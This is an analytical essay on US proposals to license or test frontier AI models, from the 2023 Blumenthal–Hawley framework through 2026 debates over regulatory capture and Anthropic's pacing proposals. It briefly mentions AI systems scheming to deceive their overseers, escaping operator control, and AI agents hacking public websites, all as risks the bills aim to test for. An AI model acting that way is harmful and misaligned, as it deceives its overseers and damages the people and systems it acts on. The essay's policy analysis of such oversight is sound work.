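Safety researchers had a more direct opportunity on 25 July, when the subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). Both had signed the pause letter. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, testified with them. At that hearing Blumenthal said he had concluded that "we need some kind of regulatory agency" (quoted in Godsoe, *US Senate pt. II*). Hawley had seemed less enthusiastic about agencies in June, when he told The Kansas City Star that a right to sue was generally a more effective check on companies than relying on administrators. The oversight body may therefore have been Blumenthal's contribution. The July witnesses could have strengthened his view, but Altman had asked for an agency two months earlier.

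Blumenthal's office credited the hearings in general and named Altman, Amodei and Smith. The senators probably combined their own long-standing concerns with ideas that both companies and safety advocates were promoting. It is impossible to distinguish the advocates' influence from the companies' based on the similarities alone.

### Fellows in Senate offices

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* raised the possibility of a less visible route of influence. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create in 2022. One fellow had joined Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI.

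Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plans, but insisted the senator made his own decisions. Horizon's director told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to particular offices. However, an Open Philanthropy web page listed drafting legislation among the fellows' tasks.

Politico also found a licensing proposal that predates all those in the table. On 19 April, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, emailed a detailed plan to members of a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wanted Congress to use licensing to limit the spread of advanced AI systems. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had asked recipients to keep the plan private because it was unfinished.

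Licensing was therefore circulating in Congress almost four weeks before Altman's testimony. But Politico did not report which offices received the plan, and nothing it published shows that Blumenthal's or Hawley's staff used it. It named no Horizon fellow in Hawley's office, although Hawley called for licences before Blumenthal's framework existed. The evidence supports a narrower claim than that of Lazzaro (2023), which summarised the findings for Fortune and described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". The funder's network had access to people who write laws, and some of its members used that access to argue for licensing. No draft or email connecting them to the framework's text has come to light.

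### Endorsements in September and October

On 12 September, Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step" and supported licensing for models and the data centres that run them. But he listed the effect on open-source models among the details Congress still had to consider.

The Center for AI Policy endorsed the framework on 24 October, more than six weeks after its release. It praised the parts on licensing, safety practices, monitoring by the oversight body, liability and export controls, but did not address deepfakes, children or consumer notices. It also asked for much of what the senators had left out, along with tougher security at AI developers and more money for the office that enforces chip export controls. The long list of additions suggests that the group had little to do with the original text.

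Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute published their letter in support of similar licensing the next day. They addressed it to eight other members of Congress, including Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, and used the framework to persuade colleagues who might write the law. Two of the recipients, Representatives Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte, sponsored frontier AI proposals in 2026, though neither proposal would require a licence for each release.

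These endorsements show that the groups agreed with much of the framework, but not that they helped write it, since anyone can endorse a published document.

### From licensing to compulsory testing

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Congress has not enacted the framework. It did act on one of the narrower proposals in 2025, when the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes.

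The senators returned to advanced models on 29 September 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that would exempt GPT-4, which they had used as an example of an advanced model in 2023. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This requirement would protect developers from a sudden expansion of the rules but make the threshold slow to adjust as algorithms improve.

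Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Department would have to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the department needed, which could include a model's code, training data and parameters. Teams of experts would try to break the model's safeguards using methods at least as good as those of real attackers. Some of the testing would be classified. The department would estimate the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by an adversary, and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people in charge of it. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that a model would meet the definition merely by disobeying an operator's instruction.

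Developers would have to comply before releasing a covered model, whether as an online service or as open weights. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily fine for failing to register. That is nearly three-quarters of the daily revenue of a company that makes $500 million a year, so few companies of that size could treat the fine as a business expense. A much larger company might find the minimum tolerable, but a court could impose more.

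The senators' 2025 bill is not quite a licensing law. A developer would have to take part in testing, but its model would not have to meet any standard. If the department found that a model could help build a weapon, it would tell the developer and recommend safeguards, but the bill does not authorize it to forbid release on that ground. Officials could perhaps delay a release by continuing the tests, since the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. The senators' 2023 framework similarly left open whether registration would give officials the power to refuse.

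Licensing is included only as a subject for study. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to give Congress a recommended plan for a permanent system, including standards, certification and licensing requirements. If the programme started as late as permitted, the plan would be based on about nine months of testing. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

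The bill includes some of the advocates' ideas that the framework left out. It has a compute threshold, and the Secretary's plan would have to account for improvements in algorithms and cover automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, which resembles the chip register and customer checks proposed in 2023. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. The bill would impose weaker controls than the framework, but it reflects a view of the danger much closer to that of the safety groups. The senators could have reached that view for many reasons, including two more years of AI progress.

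The testing condition from the 2023 licensing plan survived most directly. The bill has no public database, no rules on facial recognition or consumer notices, and no independent oversight body, though the Secretary could recommend a new agency. Liability has moved into separate bills. In July 2025 Hawley promoted one that would let authors, musicians and social media users sue AI companies for using their work or photos without permission (St. Louis Public Radio, 2025). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley also sponsored, would cover a wider range of harm.

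### The push for a vote in 2026

In September 2026, after current and former Anthropic and OpenAI staff publicly warned about extinction, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill. In their letter, they cited recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked public websites, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). These incidents made the case for independent testing more concrete than in 2023, when advocates mostly had to argue from what future models might do.

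The senators had little time and powerful opponents. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that by 16 September there was almost no chance of passing anything before the elections. Two weeks later, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that wider talks on a bipartisan safety bill had also stalled.

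At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Blumenthal again urged colleagues to support the testing bill. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, focused on liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he was planning a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who send AI agents to commit crimes.

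Recklessness usually means ignoring a known and serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. If the bill replaced existing claims, victims could be worse off. If it only added a new claim, it would help most when internal records showed that a company knew about the danger. At the same hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers, much as the safety groups had in 2023. He also warned that some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind.

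Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, while Democrats favoured mandatory safety standards. Like the AI LEAD Act, the testing bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it, and the senators would then have to reintroduce it.

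## The objection that licensing would entrench the largest companies

Critics of licensing in 2023 also argued that a licence would protect the companies already at the frontier, such as OpenAI and Google, from smaller and newer rivals. Many of them called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public.

### How a licence could protect the leaders

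The argument starts with the cost of compliance, much of which is the same for small and large developers. Both need a security plan, a testing team, lawyers and an outside auditor. Suppose these cost $10 million per model. The table compares that sum with three training budgets, assuming as before that a chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% efficiency.

| Training budget | Approximate compute | Compliance cost if every model needs a licence | Compliance cost if only models above 10^26 FLOP need one |
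|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7×10^24 FLOP | 100% of the budget | Nothing |
| $100 million | 7×10^25 FLOP | 10% | Nothing |
| $1 billion | 7×10^26 FLOP | 1% | 1% |

Without a threshold, the smallest developer pays a hundred times the rate of the largest. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP slightly favours small companies, because only the largest developer pays anything. The $10 million threshold that critics of the Center for AI Policy's first draft discussed would be far too low to have this effect.

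Even with the higher threshold, a company just above it is at a disadvantage. The start-up in the earlier examples, whose run of 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million, would spend about 7% of its budget on compliance. A fixed threshold would also cover poorer companies as computation became cheaper. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost $10 million after about seven and a half years, and compliance would double that cost.

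Waiting for a licence could also cost a start-up more than a large company. A large company could use its chips to serve customers while it waited, but a start-up that had rented chips for one training run might have no other use for them. If both left their chips idle for a month, the delay would add the same proportion to the cost of each run, provided the runs took equally long.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as a good security plan or an adequate test, and many of the people with the most expertise work for the leading developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. Those companies' engineers might honestly recommend the methods they already use, such as having a large in-house team attack each model before release. A standard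 based on that advice would cost the companies nothing extra, but a newcomer would have to hire such a team.

A licence turns these costs into a barrier to entry, because a newcomer that cannot meet the standard is barred from operating. Investors may also hesitate to fund a training run that officials could forbid. With fewer competitors, the licensed companies could charge more. R Street, a free-market think tank, describes this as a way for established companies to gain pricing power or market share by "raising their rivals' costs".

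### Who opposed licences in 2023, and what they sold

Many of the best-known opponents had a stake in open-weight models or start-ups. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist whose AI Fund builds new AI companies, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta gave its Llama models away and made its money from advertising, so a licence that made open release difficult would have disrupted its plans much more than OpenAI's.

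Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that requiring a licence to train models would be like requiring one to write code, and warned that it would concentrate power. His company depends on people sharing models freely, including the thousands of Llama 2 variants that the Center for AI Policy's critics had counted. IBM wanted to regulate uses instead of models, and in September its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, asked lawmakers to support open innovation rather than licensing. IBM sold AI tools to businesses and offered them open-weight models, including Meta's, so it too benefited from open release.

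Among investors, Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI start-ups, made the case most forcefully. In a June essay he borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He cast the people sincerely worried about AI as the Baptists and the chief executives who stood to profit from regulation as the bootleggers. Later that year his firm promised to fund political candidates who shared its views on technology.

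Staff from several of these companies signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter with 1,821 signatures. The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They included Ng, LeCun and employees of Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and the French start-up Mistral, as well as many people with no obvious commercial stake, such as the security expert Bruce Schneier and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute.

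The letter is weaker evidence against licensing than it might seem, because it never mentions licences and the signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how to manage open models. One signatory, Tim O'Reilly, had proposed a compulsory national register of large models three months earlier. Mozilla had its own stake, having announced a project in March to build open-source AI tools independently of the technology giants. *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers* (Surman and Draief, 2023) presented the project as a successor to Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser.

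The companies that favoured licensing had at least as much to gain. OpenAI sold access to closed models, and free alternatives threatened that business. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and also wanted the government to license the data centres that ran advanced models. It already owned such data centres, and few newcomers could afford to build them.

Every company's position thus suited its business. That is a reason to check the companies' claims against other evidence, but because it applies to both sides, it cannot settle which side was right.

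### Sincerity and side effects

Critics often combined two claims that need different evidence. One was that the people asking for licences were using safety as a pretext. The other was that licences would protect the largest companies even if those people were all sincere.

The charge of insincerity does not fit the safety groups well, because they asked for measures that a company seeking protection would be very unlikely to request. The pause letter asked OpenAI to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and the Center for AI Policy wanted strict liability, emergency shutdowns and prison sentences. R Street makes the more serious point that sincere campaigners can help an industry without meaning to. By persuading lawmakers to concentrate on potential harms, they create openings for company lobbyists to shape the resulting rules.

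AI company employees helped to shape the most detailed proposal of 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*. Eight of its 24 authors listed an AI company or its research laboratory among their affiliations: four named OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. A ninth was a contractor for OpenAI while working on the paper. Three of the six lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

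This supports the argument about expertise, but the paper's proposals do not look like an attempt to shut out rivals. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to delay licences until there was evidence of danger, and suggested that governments subsidise small developers' compliance costs. Sara Hooker, one of the company-affiliated authors, later wrote the best-known critique of compute thresholds.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is better evidence of a gap between what the company said in public and what it wanted. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials they were worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would impose strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.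 In September, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

The company also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have covered models whose text or images could pass for human work. It wanted exceptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of foundation models a shorter list of duties. A policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that the company had got what it asked for.

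OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and a company could reasonably want licences for the most powerful models but light rules for GPT-3. Both points weaken the charge of hypocrisy a little. However, Altman was still complaining about the EU's AI Act in May 2023, when he told reporters that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat.

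The documents also show that OpenAI sought weaker rules for itself, whereas the critics had accused it of seeking strict rules to keep others out. But weak rules can also favour large companies. Microsoft and Google argued that the Act's strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, which are often smaller than those that build general-purpose models. If lawmakers had agreed, a small recruitment firm using GPT-3 could have faced more paperwork than OpenAI.

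### An interview study of regulatory capture

The most systematic evidence on the subject comes from a 2024 paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, which defines regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a licensing law that accidentally kept out start-ups would not be capture if companies had no part in it, even though it would harm the start-ups just as much. Successful lobbying by a company to prevent a necessary law would be capture.

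Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and experts from think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the European Union and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two colleagues then classified the answers independently.

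| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a company's own safety policy as a model for regulation | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
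| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most interviewees feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars, a figure that matches the bottom row of the cost table. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

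The former congressional staffer did describe the mechanism that critics of licensing had in mind. Large companies might want the law to copy their existing practices, so that they could avoid new spending while their competitors had to catch up. California's later SB 53 partly fits this description, since it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic had done voluntarily since 2023. But publishing a framework costs little, so the law is closer to the weak regulation that most interviewees feared than to a barrier to competitors.

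The study's sample was small and not random, and its counts of how many experts mentioned a channel don't measure the channel's influence. No comparable rules were in force at the time for companies to exploit. Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose chief executive had called for licensing, and donations to RAND paid for the work. But the lobbying figures that Wei and colleagues cite come from other sources and support the same conclusion. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. The current congressional staffer also said that trade associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

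*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because of the risk of capture, but finds that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It expects pressure from other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry. A licensing office might therefore keep out useful models to protect those groups rather than AI companies.

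### Airlines and banks

The critics' best precedent is probably the American airline industry. From 1938 to 1978, an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services, and granted none. The board considered whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue against it. After Congress abolished this test of public need, new airlines entered the market even though they still needed safety certificates.

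The 2023 proposals were closer to safety certificates, since none required developers to show that the market needed another AI company. The closest to such a requirement was in the October letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, which called for developers to have to show that a model's benefits outweighed its risks. Under that rule, an established company could have argued that a rival's model offered the public little beyond what existing models did.

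The evidence from banking is more ambiguous. Americans opened about 100 new banks a year from 1990 until the financial crisis, but only about three a year from 2010 to 2013, after Congress tightened the rules. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without regulatory changes, because the economy was weak and low interest rates had reduced banks' profits. Similarly, if fewer frontier AI companies were founded after a licensing law took effect, the reason could be the rising cost of building a competitive model rather than the law.

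### Exemptions, subsidies and conflict-of-interest rules

A high threshold would spare most companies the fixed costs of licensing. In the example above, the developers with $10 million and $100 million to spend would bear none of them. A start-up trying to catch up with the leaders would benefit much less, because it has to cross the threshold to compete. Such a start-up is the company most likely to challenge OpenAI or Google, so excluding it would benefit them more than excluding a hundred smaller developers.

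Subsidies could help companies in that position. If the government paid $9 million of the start-up's $10 million compliance cost, the remaining $1 million would be about 0.7% of its training budget, compared with 1% for the billion-dollar developer. Ten such subsidies would cost $90 million, six times the current appropriation for the Commerce Department's AI testing body. A fee waiver would be cheaper but less useful. The Food and Drug Administration can waive its application fee, more than $3 million in 2023, for a small company's first drug, but the company must still pay for clinical trials that cost far more.

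The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have restricted hiring from frontier laboratories, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework also called for conflict-of-interest rules. Such measures make it harder for a company to place its own people in the regulator, or to reward officials with jobs later. But even an independent official may have to ask the companies how their models work. One of Wei's interviewees compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts were both outside the industry and unlikely to join it after leaving government.

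Wei and colleagues recommended building expertise in government and civil society and providing independent funding for academics and auditors. This would address the dependence on companies more directly than a hiring ban, but it would take years. Until then, the agency would have to rely on companies' advice to write its first standards, and those standards might be hard to change later.

Supporters of licensing can also point out that an industry may capture policy by blocking rules. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, as did Mozilla, according to the forum post *Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill*. The bill required no licence and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted almost every small developer. If the largest companies had mainly wanted rules that only they could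 afford to follow, they should have been more favourable to the bill.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats the absence of rules as neutral, but it does not show that a licensing office would be safe from influence. Companies that had failed to stop a licensing law would have strong reason to try to shape how the office applied it.

### The harder case of open weights

None of these replies works well for open-weight models. Licences for them would be harder to get because nobody can recall copies of a model once its weights are released, and subsidies and conflict-of-interest rules would not change this.

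Exempting small developers doesn't solve the problem either, because many of them build on large open-weight models trained by others. A start-up can download Llama 3.1 for free and adapt it, whereas training a model with as much compute would cost about $53 million under the earlier assumptions. If a licensing office refused to let the original developer publish such a model's parameters, even an exempt start-up would have to find the $53 million or become a customer of a closed-model company such as OpenAI.

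The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to a scheme by established drug companies to make approval of generic drugs so expensive that none reach the market. The comparison works quite well, since an open-weight model is a cheap substitute for an expensive product. But a generic drug is as safe as the original, while an open-weight model may be more dangerous than a closed one with similar abilities, because users can remove its safeguards.

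The harm to competition would depend mainly on how officials treated uncertainty. If most open-weight models met Anderljung and colleagues' standard of posing no severe risk, start-ups would lose little. Under the October letter's burden of proof, developers of open-weight models would often have been unable to show that nobody could make their models dangerous, so licensing would probably have entrenched the largest companies, as critics predicted. The loss of competition would be worth accepting for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

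### Amodei and Sacks

The dispute returned in 2026, with Amodei as the main target. In June he proposed requiring outside testing of models above a compute threshold and giving the government power to block deployment. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

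In September Amodei went further and called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, first attacked the companies' motives. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported his suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the September alarm. Sacks did not defend the companies' pace, and Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, described him as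 wanting product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline them.

Others were suspicious of Amodei for the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead can benefit if everyone slows down, because rivals have less chance to overtake it.

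On 30 November Amodei published more detailed proposals for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) groups them under five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or release, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

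Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if a lab sells a single family of models. He thought the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

The complaint about fixed costs is sound for the first three principles, since every covered company would need the assessments, tests and evaluators. Whether these principles would affect custom models depends on how the law is drafted. Under a threshold like the one in Amodei's June plan, a small model that a business trained from scratch would be exempt. But a business might instead adapt a large model into 50 versions for different departments. If only the original needs testing, its developer pays the assumed $10 million once. If each version counts as a new model, the business would owe $500 million and will give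 up. A law could prevent this by exempting versions that take little extra training, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and customise.

The charge of regulatory capture applies less well to the speed limit, because a waiting period between models mostly constrains companies at the frontier and gives those behind them time to catch up. A writer speaking for Anthropic defended its proposals in similar terms, saying in a post preserved by The Code/X Archive that the company tried to design rules that slow frontier companies and give small ones an advantage. Lawfare also noted that Amodei repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for young companies away from the frontier. Neither position would do much to reassure a start-up that wants to reach the frontier itself.

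Amodei also has a commercial reason, unrelated to start-ups, for wanting a law. If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI and Google can take its customers. Amodei argued that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. According to his essay, Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. These sacrifices are evidence against the claim that the alarm is only a pretext, though a six-week delay is a modest one for a company in the lead.

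### Do the largest companies want licences now?

Critics predicted in 2023 that established companies would seek licensing. The table compares what four of those companies wanted that year with what they or their leaders said around the end of November 2026.

| Company | 2023 | Around the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A federal agency to license advanced models | Shared limits on superintelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold |
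| Microsoft | Licences for models and data centres | Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sees "no path forward without regulation" |
| Google | Oversight by existing agencies instead of a new AI department | Hassabis endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control of AI |
| Anthropic | A confidential government registry of large training runs | Government power to block training or release |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI described something close to a licence. Anthropic has moved towards licensing since 2023. OpenAI has been less consistent. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and earlier in 2026 it did not want officials to be able to refuse a release. Its November proposal would make developers prove their safeguards before going further, which would amount to a licence if a government judged the proof. Suleyman's and Hassabis's statements are compatible with almost any kind of regulation.

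The prediction therefore looks better in late 2026 than it did two years earlier, when most of the largest companies were fighting SB 1047, a bill that didn't require a licence. But the critics' explanation, that large companies wanted to exclude smaller rivals, doesn't explain the change well. Small companies were already struggling to afford frontier models in 2024, so large companies that wanted protection should have supported SB 1047 too. The companies' view of the danger changed more in 2026 than their interest in protection did. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

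The companies have not yet obtained a barrier to entry. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and Congress had passed no new law by early December. Their position on the MONITOR Act would be clearer evidence of what they want than their leaders' essays, because a company that lobbied for the bill would be accepting a regulator's power to refuse its own products as well as its rivals'.
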